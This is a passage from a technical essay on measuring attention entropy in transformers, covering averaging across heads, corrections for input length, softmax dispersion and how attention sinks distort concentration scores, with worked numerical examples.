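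Many papers average over heads first. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* and *EMAformer* (2025), which studies a forecasting model whose tokens are whole time series, both do this within each layer. The resulting number describes the layer's combined attention, so it can't show whether any particular head is concentrated.

*Should We Attend More or Less?* also averages over heads first, then applies a second softmax to ensure the result is a probability distribution. An average of attention rows is already a probability distribution, and the extra softmax removes nearly all the differences between rows. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the largest output can be at most *e* ≈ 2.72 times the smallest. For 100 keys, the entropy after the second softmax is 4.605 nats if attention is uniform and 4.595 if it is all on one key.

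The order of operations doesn't always affect a paper's conclusions. *Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) uses attention entropy to decide when a model that segments images should reason step by step. Averaging the heads before taking the entropy selected the same layers as averaging them afterward, with a similar threshold and comparable performance. But this application only requires a signal for each layer, not information about individual heads.

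Even when calculated in the correct order, a mean over heads can hide large differences between them. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) measures 100 heads in a model that passes its input through the same five blocks six times. The mean entropy stays between 2.77 and 3.00 nats, but one block contains both a head at 0.30, which attends mainly to the previous token, and a head at 4.87. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) finds that most heads in the language model BLOOM-1b7 give the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80% of it. About 63% of the 384 heads are below the paper's cutoff of 50%, so the mean would be roughly 30%, a value that few heads have.

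### Using both quantities on purpose

The gap between the two quantities measures how much the rows differ. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, used this gap to find out whether the heads of an image model specialise in different parts of an image. They started from DINOv2, a method for training image models without labels, and added two training objectives. For each image they chose a random box. For the first objective, they switched off all the heads in the last layer except the five that attended most to the box, and trained the output of those five to match a teacher model's output for the cropped box. The second objective did the same for the area outside the box, with the box masked in the teacher's image.

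They then computed the normalised entropy of the last layer's attention, averaged over the ImageNet-1k validation images.

| Training | Mean of the heads' entropies | Entropy of the heads' mean attention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.042 |
| DINOv2 with both objectives | 0.749 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

The individual heads became more concentrated, but together they still covered almost as much of the image, so they must attend to different places. A fall in both columns would have meant that the layer as a whole had narrowed.

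The gap is easier to interpret in nats. With 196 patches per image, it grows from about 0.22 to 0.88. The exponentials of these values, 1.25 and 2.4, are how many equally large groups of heads, attending to entirely separate areas, would produce the same gaps. The new objectives therefore make the heads more diverse, but 2.4 groups in a layer of 16 heads still means a great deal of overlap.

The same calculation works for one head across inputs if the keys correspond. A large gap then means that the head attends to different keys on different inputs. Keys correspond in a table, where the third column has the same meaning in every row, but not in text, where the third tokens of two texts are unrelated. For text, the mean row only shows how attention depends on position.

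### Attention given and attention received

All the entropies so far describe the attention that a query gives. One can also ask how the attention in a whole sequence is distributed over the tokens that receive it. The share that token *j* receives, and the entropy of these shares, are

$$r_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad H_{\text{rec}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} r_j \log r_j$$

The shares are the mean of all the rows in the sequence, so *H*_rec also averages before taking the entropy and can't be lower than the mean entropy of the rows. Three simple heads on a 100-token text with a causal mask illustrate how extreme the difference can be.

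| Where each query attends | Last row | Mean over rows | Received attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all visible tokens | 4.61 | 3.64 | 4.19 |
| Only to the previous token | 0 | 0 | 4.59 |
| Only to the first token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A head that attends to the previous token has perfectly concentrated rows, but nearly every token receives an equal share of attention. (The first token has no previous token, so it attends to itself.) Received attention therefore distinguishes this head from one that always attends to the first token, which the entropy of the rows can't do. But received attention is a poor measure of how selective a head is, because by that measure the previous-token head would be less selective than a head that attends evenly to everything.

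In *Value Residual Learning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the entropy of received attention to study how attention gathers on a few tokens in deep models. They label it "Attention Entropy" in their plots, so a reader could easily mistake it for the usual entropy of each attention row. They also write that a higher value means more clustering, but by their formula the entropy is highest when every token receives the same share of attention. Anyone using their plots needs to check whether higher values mean more or less clustering.

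### When one head has two modes

A single head can behave in two distinct ways on the same text, like the BERT head that links objects to their verbs. Suppose a head has an entropy of 0.1 nats on 80% of its rows, where it attends almost entirely to the first token, and 3.69 nats on the other 20%, where it spreads its attention evenly over 40 keys. Its mean entropy is 0.82 nats, although no row has an entropy close to that. If another dataset raised the share of broad rows to 30%, the mean would rise to 1.18 nats, even though the entropy of each type of row stayed the same.

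When entropy is converted to an effective number of keys, the score also depends on whether the rows are averaged before or after the conversion. For this head, the exponential of the mean entropy is 2.3 keys and the mean of the rows' effective numbers is 8.9, and again neither describes a typical row.

To save computation on long inputs, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, classify heads by their maximum entropy rather than their mean. They plotted entropy query by query for the heads of two language models and found that some heads stayed near zero throughout, while others fluctuated. They call a head "rigid" on an input if its highest entropy over all segments of the input is at most 0.00001 nats, which requires the largest weight in each row to leave less than a millionth for all the other keys combined. One segment with broad attention is enough to make a head "dynamic",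 whereas a single segment at 3 nats would add only 0.03 nats to a mean over 100 segments.

They also found that the same head can be rigid on one input and dynamic on another. To reduce computation, they measured this on an approximate attention matrix that represents each segment by the extreme values of its queries and keys, so results on the exact rows may differ somewhat.

The maximum suits their purpose, but it depends on a single extreme value. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of row entropy describe a head better. In the example with two modes they are 0.1, 0.1 and 3.69, which shows that the mean of 0.82 is misleading. A histogram is even better if there are only a few heads to show.

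The standard deviation of the document means measures how much a head varies between documents, which can't be read from percentiles of rows. Suppose two heads both have an entropy of 0.5 on half of their rows and 2.5 on the other half. The first switches between the two values within every document, so each document has a mean of 1.5. The second has 0.5 throughout some documents and 2.5 throughout the rest. Their means and percentiles are identical, but the standard deviation of the document means is 0 for the first head and 1 for the second, whose score therefore depends heavily on which documents are sampled. The spread between documents is also the basis for a confidence interval when comparing datasets, because rows from the same document are not independent.

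A reported spread also needs a label identifying what it was computed over. In Kobyzev and colleagues' entropy figures, the shaded band is the standard deviation over samples, after averaging over heads. In their figures on which types of token receive attention, a similar band is the standard deviation over heads. A narrow band in the entropy figures would mean that the layer's average entropy varies little between samples, but its heads could still differ widely.

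## Correcting for input length

A head can have higher entropy on one dataset than on another just because the texts are longer. Entropy can't exceed log *n*, where *n* is the number of visible keys, and this maximum rises from 2.77 nats with 16 keys to 6.93 with 1,024. Softmax also tends to bring entropy closer to the maximum as the number of keys grows. The usual correction is to divide entropy by log *n*, but for many heads the result still rises or falls with length.

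### Why attention spreads out on longer inputs

Suppose a head gives one key a score 5 higher than every other key, whatever the input length. The exponential of 5 is about 148, so this key gets about 148 times the weight of each other key. With *n* keys in total, its weight is about 148/(148 + *n* − 1).

| Visible keys | Weight on the top key | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of keys |
|---|---|---|---|
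| 16 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 128 | 0.54 | 2.92 | 18.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 6.43 | 622 |
| 8,192 | 0.02 | 8.94 | 7,629 |

The head scores the key above the others by the same margin in every row of the table. But an exponential is never zero, so each of the other keys gets a little weight, and with 1,024 keys these weights add up to 87% of the total.

The same thing happens whenever the scores stay within fixed limits. If every score lies between −*B* and *B*, the exponential of a score is at most exp(*B*), and the sum of all *n* exponentials is at least *n* exp(−*B*). So no weight can exceed

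$$\alpha_j \leq \frac{e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}$$

Taking logarithms, −log α_j is at least log *n* − 2*B* for every key. Entropy is the weighted average of these values of −log α_j, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them:

$$H \geq \log n - 2B$$

Only the differences between scores matter, so we can replace 2*B* with the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest. In the example the spread is 5, so with 1,024 keys the entropy must be at least 1.93 nats. The bound is loose, since the true entropy is 6.43 nats, but it grows without limit as *n* does.

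Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) state in *LM-Infinite* that if attention scores are bounded, a language model's attention entropy grows to infinity as the text gets longer. They also measured attention entropy in Meta's Llama-2 and found that it rose roughly with the logarithm of the context length.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a transformer's attention scores are bounded if its inputs come from a finite vocabulary. The vectors entering the first layer then lie in a closed, bounded region. A feedforward layer is a continuous function, so its outputs also lie in such a region. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which stays within the same bounds as those vectors, however many there are. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits at every layer, and so do their dot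 products. As a result, for any positive threshold, every weight in a row falls below it once the input is long enough.

To see the effect in a trained model, Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for the largest number in increasingly long lists. The entropy of the first-layer heads rose with list length. Entropy would also rise in a head that had always attended uniformly, so this result alone doesn't show that the heads became less selective. The researchers also trained a single head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the set size. Part of this spread may be due to closer competition, since a larger random sample usually contains more values near the maximum.

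The proof doesn't establish how soon dispersion becomes noticeable, which depends on the spread of the scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues found an average spread of 5.69 across Gemma 2B's heads, and a range of 2.28 to 14.78. If a row with 4,000 visible keys has a spread of 5.69, no key can have more than about 7% of the weight. With a spread of 14.78, one key could still have 99.8%, and its weight would not have to fall below half until the row had about 2.6 million keys. So only some heads could stay concentrated at any length people are likely to test.

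The theorem doesn't apply to some heads. It assumes that a score is just a dot product, but a method called ALiBi also subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between query and key. This penalty is unbounded, so the scores are too. If all the dot products are equal and the penalty is 0.5 per token, each key gets about 61% of the weight of the key after it, and the effective number of keys levels off at about 5.5 as the text gets longer. In a layer with a sliding window, a query sees only the most recent tokens, so *n* stops growing and should be set to the size of the window. Using the length of the text would make the head seem more concentrated than it is.

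### Normalised entropy

Dividing by the ceiling gives normalised entropy, and subtracting that from 1 gives the concentration score, which some work on visual attention uses:

$$\tilde{H} = \frac{H}{\log n}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log n} = \frac{D}{\log n}$$

Here *D* is the divergence from uniform. Both scores run from 0 to 1 for any *n* above 1. They are undefined when only one key is visible, so the first row of a causal model's attention matrix has to be left out.

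The two datasets that Gupta and colleagues gave to TabPFN-2.5 show why entropy needs correcting for input length. One had 3 features and the other had 50. The software turns *d* features into 2*d* + 1 by adding a transformed copy of each and one extra feature. The model then groups these in threes and appends a token for the label, which makes 4 blocks for the first dataset and 35 for the second, counting the label token. The blocks are the keys, so entropy can reach 1.39 nats on the first dataset and 3.56 on the second. Gupta and colleagues therefore divided the entropy by the logarithm of the number of blocks.

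One head in layer 6 had the same normalised entropy, 0.21, on both datasets. Its raw entropy was 0.29 nats on the small dataset, or about 1.3 effective blocks out of 4, and 0.75 nats on the large one, or about 2.1 out of 35. By raw entropy, the head is therefore more concentrated on the small dataset. By divergence from uniform, it is more concentrated on the large dataset, at 2.81 nats compared with 1.10 on the small one. All three descriptions are correct, so calling the head "equally selective" on both datasets depends on choosing normalised entropy as the measure.

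Normalised entropy doesn't remove the effect of softmax either. Dividing the bound by log *n* shows that normalised entropy is at least 1 − 2*B*/log *n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) define "complete dispersion" as this limit and prove that softmax with bounded scores always reaches it. For example, if a head has no particular preferences and its scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, its entropy is about half a nat below log *n*, as in the untrained model described earlier. Its normalised entropy is then 0.82 with 16 keys and 0.93 with 1,024, although its scores follow the same distribution in both cases.

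Vasylenko and colleagues propose replacing softmax with entmax, a function that can give low-scoring keys a weight of exactly zero. With entmax, entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of keys with nonzero weight, and adding keys that get zero weight doesn't raise it. A length correction that suits a softmax model may therefore be wrong for an entmax model.

### What each measure holds constant

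A good correction should give a head the same score at every length if its behaviour stays the same, but "the same behaviour" can mean different things. For example, one head might always divide its attention evenly among 4 keys, and another among a quarter of the visible keys. The table includes both, along with the head from the first example, which scores one key 5 higher than the rest.

| Head | Visible keys | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Divergence from uniform (nats) |
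|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to 4 keys | 16 | 1.39 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| Attends to 4 keys | 1,024 | 1.39 | 0.2 | 5.55 |
| Attends to a quarter of the keys | 16 | 1.39 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| Attends to a quarter of the keys | 1,024 | 5.55 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Scores one key 5 higher | 16 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.22 |
| Scores one key 5 higher | 1,024 | 6.43 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The first two heads, one attending to 4 keys and the other to a quarter of the keys, are indistinguishable when there are 16 keys. With 1,024 keys, raw entropy is unchanged for the first head and divergence from uniform is unchanged for the second, but normalised entropy falls for the first and rises for the second. If a researcher compared short and long texts using only the concentration score, the first head would seem more selective on the long texts and the second less selective.

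Normalised entropy stays constant across input lengths for a head that attends evenly to √*n* of its *n* keys. Such a head attends to 4 keys out of 16 or 32 out of 1,024, and scores 0.5 in both cases. Other constant scores correspond to other powers of *n*. Some heads may behave roughly like this, but researchers rarely have a reason to expect it, so it is an odd assumption to build into the standard correction.

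All three measures change with input length for the head that scores one key 5 higher than the rest. This is reasonable, because the top key's share of the output falls from 91% to 13%. Comparing weights within a row shows whether the head's preference has changed. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights equals the difference between their scores, so for the top weight and a typical one it is 5 at both lengths.

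The choice of measure doesn't always matter in practice. If a head has 16 keys per row in one dataset and 1,024 in another, log *n* is 4.16 nats higher in the second.

- If its entropy falls, all three measures show that it is more concentrated on the longer inputs.
- If its entropy rises by more than 4.16 nats, all three show that it is less concentrated.
- If its entropy rises by less than 4.16 nats, raw entropy shows broader attention and divergence from uniform shows narrower attention.

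In the last case, the researcher has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Raw entropy, or the effective number of keys, suits heads that attend to a fixed number of tokens, like the BERT head that links an object to its verb. Divergence from uniform suits heads that attend to a fixed share of the text. The exponential of −*D* is the effective number of keys divided by *n*, so researchers can report it as a share. For the second head in the table, that share is 25%.

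Plotting a head's entropy against log *n* within a single dataset can help show which description fits the head, since *n* grows along each text in a causal model. A slope near 0 suggests that the head attends to a fixed number of keys, and a slope near 1 suggests that it attends to a fixed share of them. The head that scores one key 5 higher than the others has an average slope of 1.4 between 16 and 1,024 keys, because its attention disperses as *n* grows. The plot is not conclusive, because the content may also change along the text.

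The right length correction probably differs between heads. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a language model with 120 million parameters in which each head learned to scale its attention scores by its own function of the input length *n*. The heads learned clearly different functions, and a simple formula based on log *n* fitted many of them poorly. Ordinary models can't adjust their scores this way, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

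### Top-*k* entropy, fixed positions and matched lengths

An alternative to rescaling entropy is to compute it over a fixed number of keys. Top-*k* entropy, introduced earlier, has a ceiling of log *k* for every row with at least *k* keys. For the head that scores one key 5 higher than the rest, top-16 entropy is 0.56 nats with either 16 or 1,024 keys, because rescaling the 16 largest weights to sum to 1 brings the top one back to 0.91. That is convenient for studying how the head scores keys relative to each other. But with 1,024 keys, the top 16 have only 14% of the weight, so the score leaves out most of the head's attention. Anyone who reports top-*k* entropy should also report the total weight on those keys.

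Top-16 entropy also can't distinguish a head that attends to 16 keys from one that attends to 256. For the head that attends to a quarter of the keys, the measure rises from 1.39 nats to its maximum of 2.77, and it would stay there for any longer input.

Some models select only *k* keys for a head to attend to, which limits the head's entropy to at most log *k*. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) prove in *DashAttention* that an average of softmax rows disperses just as a single row does, so dispersion can return in models that choose the keys by averaging softmax weights over several heads. Their design selects blocks of text with entmax, so the number of selected blocks varies. On one 16,000-token input, the early layers kept more of the text than the middle layers. The number of keys that can receive weight therefore differs between layers for the same text, and anyone reporting a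 normalised score needs to state whether it is based on the number of visible keys or selected keys.

Another option is to use a fixed set of positions. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, the reinforcement learning study discussed earlier, includes a variant that keeps only the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights. Every row with at least 256 keys then has the same maximum entropy, but the score can be badly misleading for heads that attend to recent tokens. Suppose a head puts 99.9% of its weight on the previous token and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over 2,000 earlier ones. The entropy of the full row is 0.016 nats. The first 256 positions hold only part of that 0.1%, spread evenly, so their entropy after rescaling is 5.55 nats, the maximum. The first positions also include any attention sink at the start of the text, which is a separate problem.

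The cleanest solution is to compare inputs of the same length. When *n* is equal, raw entropy, normalised entropy and divergence from uniform all rank rows the same way, so any of them will do. In a causal model, one can compare rows from the same range of positions, such as 200 to 250 in both datasets, without cutting the texts.

Matching has drawbacks, though. Suppose one dataset consists of short questions and the other of articles. Only unusually long questions will reach position 200, and in an article that position may still be in the introduction, so the comparison would miss whatever the head does later. For datasets that differ greatly in length, I would report the matched comparison first and the full-length scores second, with *n* beside them.

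The common length should also be one that the model can handle. Meta trained Llama-2 on segments of about 4,000 tokens. On academic papers, Han and colleagues found that its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.8 at 4,000 tokens to about 8,500 at 8,000. They attribute the failure partly to entropy rising beyond its range in training. Correcting for length can't fix entropy scores from the longer inputs, because the model no longer works at that length.

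### Which findings survive a change of measure

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* repeats its analysis with several of these measures. The study trained Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems. It ranked the tokens of each response by normalised entropy in one middle layer, and called the lowest 20% "anchors" and the highest 20% "explorers". The responses could run to 8,192 tokens, so *n* varied widely within a response. A token that attends evenly to 20 keys has a normalised entropy of 0.57 when 200 keys are visible and 0.39 when 2,200 are.

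The study compared the two groups using normalised entropy, raw entropy, raw entropy within the first 512 response tokens, and top-256 entropy. With all four measures, anchors needed fewer keys than explorers to reach a given share of the attention mass. A separate analysis tracked raw, top-*k* and fixed-position entropy during training, and explorers generally had higher entropy than anchors throughout. These results are reassuring but not surprising, since the study defined the groups by entropy and the number of keys needed is another measure of concentration.

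The findings about distance were not robust. With normalised entropy, anchors attended slightly farther away than explorers, but with raw entropy, explorers attended much farther away than anchors. The gap shrank considerably within the first 512 response tokens and was weak with top-256 entropy. According to the paper, raw entropy can be higher late in a response, where more distant keys are also available, so ranking by raw entropy partly ranks tokens by position. Normalised entropy may have the opposite bias. If many tokens attend to a fixed number of keys, their normalised entropy falls as the response goes on, so late tokens are more likely to count as anchors. The study sensibly concludes that entropy separates the groups by concentration, not distance.

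The training experiments used groups defined by normalised entropy, so the agreement between measures doesn't show that training on explorers selected by raw entropy would have the same effect. Position alone doesn't explain the results. Training on only the first 20% of each response almost completely failed, and training on only the last 20% did worse than training on every token. Neither matched the results of training on anchors or explorers.

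### Hidden differences in the number of keys

Matching texts by word or character count doesn't guarantee that they have the same number of keys, *n*. One model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, may split a sentence into 20 tokens while another's splits it into 30, which raises the maximum entropy by 0.41 nats. Even with a single tokeniser, code or text in a less common language often takes more tokens than English text with the same number of characters.

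Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, report raw entropy for inputs of different lengths. They gave three models puzzles made of coloured grids, written out as text, and plotted the entropy of each layer for one puzzle with small grids and one with large grids. Doubling both sides of a grid quadruples the number of cells, which adds 1.39 nats to the maximum possible entropy if each cell takes the same number of tokens. The models also use different tokenisers, so the same puzzle can have a different length in each. One model's entropy began at 4 to 4.4 nats and another's at 5.5 to 6, but two heads covering the same share of their inputs would also differ by 1.5 nats if one had 4.5 times as many keys.

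Comparisons within one model and one puzzle avoid this problem. Nishat and colleagues compared two versions of their encoder-decoder model, which reads the puzzle with one network and writes the answer with another. Entropy stayed between about 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the version trained on small grids, but fell to about 1 nat in the final layers of the version trained on large grids. Both versions had the same input and tokeniser, so a difference in *n* can't explain the drop. The result still comes from selected puzzles, and Nishat and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

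For image models, *n* depends on the resolution and the patch size. The vision transformers of Santiago Toledo and Martínez divided each image into 64 patches. Doubling the image's width and height at the same patch size would give 256 patches, and a head that covered the same part of the picture would have 1.39 nats more entropy. Its divergence from uniform would stay the same, so divergence is the better measure for comparing resolutions. In TabPFN, *n* depends on how the model groups features. Version 2.5 groups them in threes, which turns the larger dataset's 101 processed features into 34 groups, but an earlier version groups them in pairs, which would give 51. The safest approach is therefore to record *n* from the attention row itself, after the model has processed the input.

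## Handling attention to first tokens and delimiters

A head can also score as concentrated because it puts most of its weight on a token that contributes little to its output. Suppose a query sees 101 keys and gives the first one a weight of 0.9, while the other 100 share the rest equally. The entropy is 0.79 nats and the concentration score is 0.83. Without the first key, the remaining weights are uniform and the score is 0. If the first token adds almost nothing to the output, the head is effectively averaging the other 100 tokens, despite its score of 0.83.

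Such a token is called an attention sink. In causal language models, it is usually the first token, often a special start token that the tokeniser puts before every text.

### Separator tokens in BERT

In an early example, Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, [SEP]. Most of their inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would give [SEP] about 1/64 of the total.

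Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", something a head does when its function doesn't apply to the current word. They doubted that [SEP] collects information about a passage for other heads to read, because heads would then attend broadly when the query is [SEP], and in fact more than 90% of the attention from these queries goes to the two separators. To test the no-op explanation, they computed how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing the weight on [SEP] makes very little difference to the loss. The short [SEP] vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later measured help to explain why.

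The token that receives the most attention can vary with the task. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined where [CLS] attends in the last layer of BERT models fine-tuned on individual tasks. For most tasks, [CLS] attended most to [SEP], but for three it attended most to punctuation. On program code, *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very low attention to both [CLS] and [SEP]. However, that study divides the total attention to each token by the number of times the token occurs, so its values aren't directly comparable with Clark and colleagues' shares.

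### Why sinks form

The simplest explanation for heavy attention to first tokens is that softmax weights have to sum to one. When no key matches a query well, the weight still has to go to some token, and early tokens are visible to every query. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes this explanation to Xiao and colleagues (2023).

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small models with different kinds of attention and compared their sink rates. They count a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3, and they call the share of such heads the sink rate. A model with ordinary softmax had a sink rate of 18.18%. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each key separately and doesn't make the weights sum to one, lowered the rate to 0.44%. Rescaling the sigmoid scores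 to sum to one raised it to 30.24%. In models with a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.11% for softmax and 2.46% for the sigmoid without rescaling, while the prediction loss was similar (3.07 and 3.10, respectively).

In another variant, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learnable key with its value fixed at zero, so attending to it adds nothing to the output. About 73% of heads then had their sink on the extra key and none had it on the first token, while the loss stayed about the same. These models therefore seem to need somewhere to put spare attention, but it doesn't have to be a token in the text.

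The causal mask helps explain why the first token usually gets this role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first token, which can't receive information from any of them. In Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token jumps around layer 2, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that the length of the token's residual-stream vector jumps at the same layer. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces these long vectors to a small set of neurons and supports this with an ablation experiment.

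The model rescales the residual stream before each head computes its keys, so a long residual vector doesn't produce a long key. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token's key still has a high dot product with most queries because it points in nearly the same direction as they do.

The attention sink can move from the first token to another token if that token is more predictable. When Gu and colleagues trained models with the same token always in second position, about 69% of heads had a sink on that token and none had one on the first. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) repeated the experiment with the fixed token in later positions, and found that the first token became the sink again once the fixed token was at about the 16th position or later.

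Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that a sink is useful because it limits how much information mixes between tokens. Every head averages information from several tokens, and after many layers of averaging the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a token with a short value vector slows this process because it leaves the current token almost unchanged.

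Two predictions of this account hold up fairly well. The first is that longer texts should produce more sinks, because they allow more mixing. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token pieces and much more common in those trained on longer pieces. The second prediction is that larger models should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the start token was 46% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% for 70 billion and 78% for 405 billion.

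Their experiment on Google's Gemma 7B is harder to interpret. They changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and the effect spread much further through the model when they left out the start token. But leaving out the start token can damage a model in other ways, as their training experiments show. Gu and colleagues' results with sigmoid models also suggest that a language model can work without sinks if its attention weights don't have to sum to one.

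These explanations are compatible, and sinks may not all have the same cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that each component of GPT-2's sink is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. Sinks may also carry content. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that affects the text the model generates. It's therefore safer to measure how much the sink contributes to a head's output than to assume that it contributes nothing.

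### How sink strength depends on the input

Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on natural text, on random sequences of tokens, and on a single token repeated throughout.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0% |

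Random text weakens the sink only moderately, so the meaning of the text can't be the main cause. Repeating one token removes the sink entirely in three of the models, because they don't add position information to the token vectors. All the tokens enter the first layer with the same vector, and any weighted average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so the tokens stay identical through this layer and every later one. Since the first token develops an unusually long vector, all its copies do as well, and the attention spreads over them.

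GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so repeated tokens have different input vectors. When Gu and colleagues swapped the first position's vector with the fifth's, 57.63% of heads had an attention sink on the fifth token and 1.44% had one on the first.

Sink rates were similar across 17 domains of natural text, including code, legal text, emails and mathematics, with a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3, and fluctuated slightly with 0.4. But a sink rate can stay constant while entropy changes a lot. For example, a head whose weight on the first token rises from 0.5 to 0.9 counts as having a sink at both values. If the other weights, renormalized to sum to 1, have an entropy of 3 nats in both cases, the entropy of the full row falls from 2.19 to 0.63 nats.

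Sink rates are also easy to confuse with sink mass, the share of attention weight that the sink receives. Barbero and colleagues report that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have a sink mass above 0.8. That guarantees an average sink mass of only about 63%, though they describe the model as placing almost 80% of its attention on the start token.

Whether an input has a start token can affect attention concentration more than its content does. Barbero and colleagues trained one model with a start token always in the first position, and another with markers only at the ends of documents.

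| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed start token | Start token and text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No fixed start token | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Fixed start token | Start token and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Fixed start token | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |

Without its start token, the second model loses both its sinks and most of its ability to predict text, so its entropy scores would come from a malfunctioning model. Anyone comparing datasets should therefore check that the software adds the start token to both, if the model was trained with one. Removing the sink's weight from the results afterwards does not cause this problem, because the model has still run normally.

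Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as inputs get longer, especially with a high threshold, so a comparison of sink rates also needs inputs of equal length.

The sink isn't always on the first token. In attention patterns shown by Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2-7B divides the weight between two sinks. When a model has no start token, the first delimiter can share the role. In an OLMo model, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found many heads that divided their attention between the first token and the first delimiter of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", even when the tokens were shuffled. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that sinks can move or disappear from one step to the next in language models that write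 by repeatedly filling in masked text. Plotting the average weight on each position and on punctuation therefore helps in deciding which tokens to treat as sinks.

### Splitting the entropy

Let *m* be the sink mass of a row, and suppose the sink is the first key. Dividing the other weights by 1 − *m* gives a new row that sums to one:

$$\beta_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-m} \quad \text{for } j \geq 2$$

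This is the same row that the softmax would give if it left out the first key's score. Since log α_j = log(1 − *m*) + log β_j, the entropy of the full row is

$$H = -m \log m - \sum_{j \geq 2} \alpha_j \log \alpha_j = -m \log m - (1-m)\log(1-m) - (1-m)\sum_{j \geq 2} \beta_j \log \beta_j$$

The first two terms on the right are the entropy of a choice between the sink and everything else. Calling this *h*(*m*), and the entropy of the remaining weights *H*_rest, gives

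$$H = h(m) + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

This is exact for any row with a sink mass below 1. In the opening example, *h*(0.9) is 0.325 nats and *H*_rest is log 100, or 4.605 nats, so the total is 0.325 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.79 nats. The remaining weights are uniform, but their entropy is multiplied by 0.1, so it adds only 0.46 nats to the total.

If a model has several sinks, *m* is their combined weight, and the formula gains a term for how the head divides its weight among them:

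$$H = h(m) + m\,H_{\text{sink}} + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

It is best to report *m* and *H*_rest separately, because a fall in total entropy could mean that the head attends more to the sink, selects more narrowly among the other tokens, or both. To normalise *H*_rest, one should divide it by the logarithm of the number of keys left after removing the sinks, not by log *n*.

Reporting only *H*_rest would also lose information. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies exclude special tokens, and warns against drawing conclusions from attention between words alone if the model relies on attention to those tokens. A head with a sink mass of 0.95 may have the same *H*_rest as a head with a sink mass of 0.05, even though it gives the remaining tokens only 5% of its attention and the other head gives them 95%.

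Averaging needs some care, because a plain mean of *H*_rest gives every row the same influence. Suppose a head has one row with a sink mass of 0.99 and a remaining entropy of 4.6 nats, and another with 0.1 and 0.5 nats. The plain mean is 2.55 nats, although almost all of the weight outside the sink is in the narrow row. Weighting each row by 1 − *m* gives 0.55:

$$\bar{H}_{\text{rest}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-m_i)\,H_{\text{rest},i}}{\sum_i (1-m_i)}$$

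With this weighted average, the split also holds for the whole dataset, so the mean entropy equals the mean of *h*(*m*) plus the weighted average multiplied by the mean of 1 − *m*.

### When the remainder is too small

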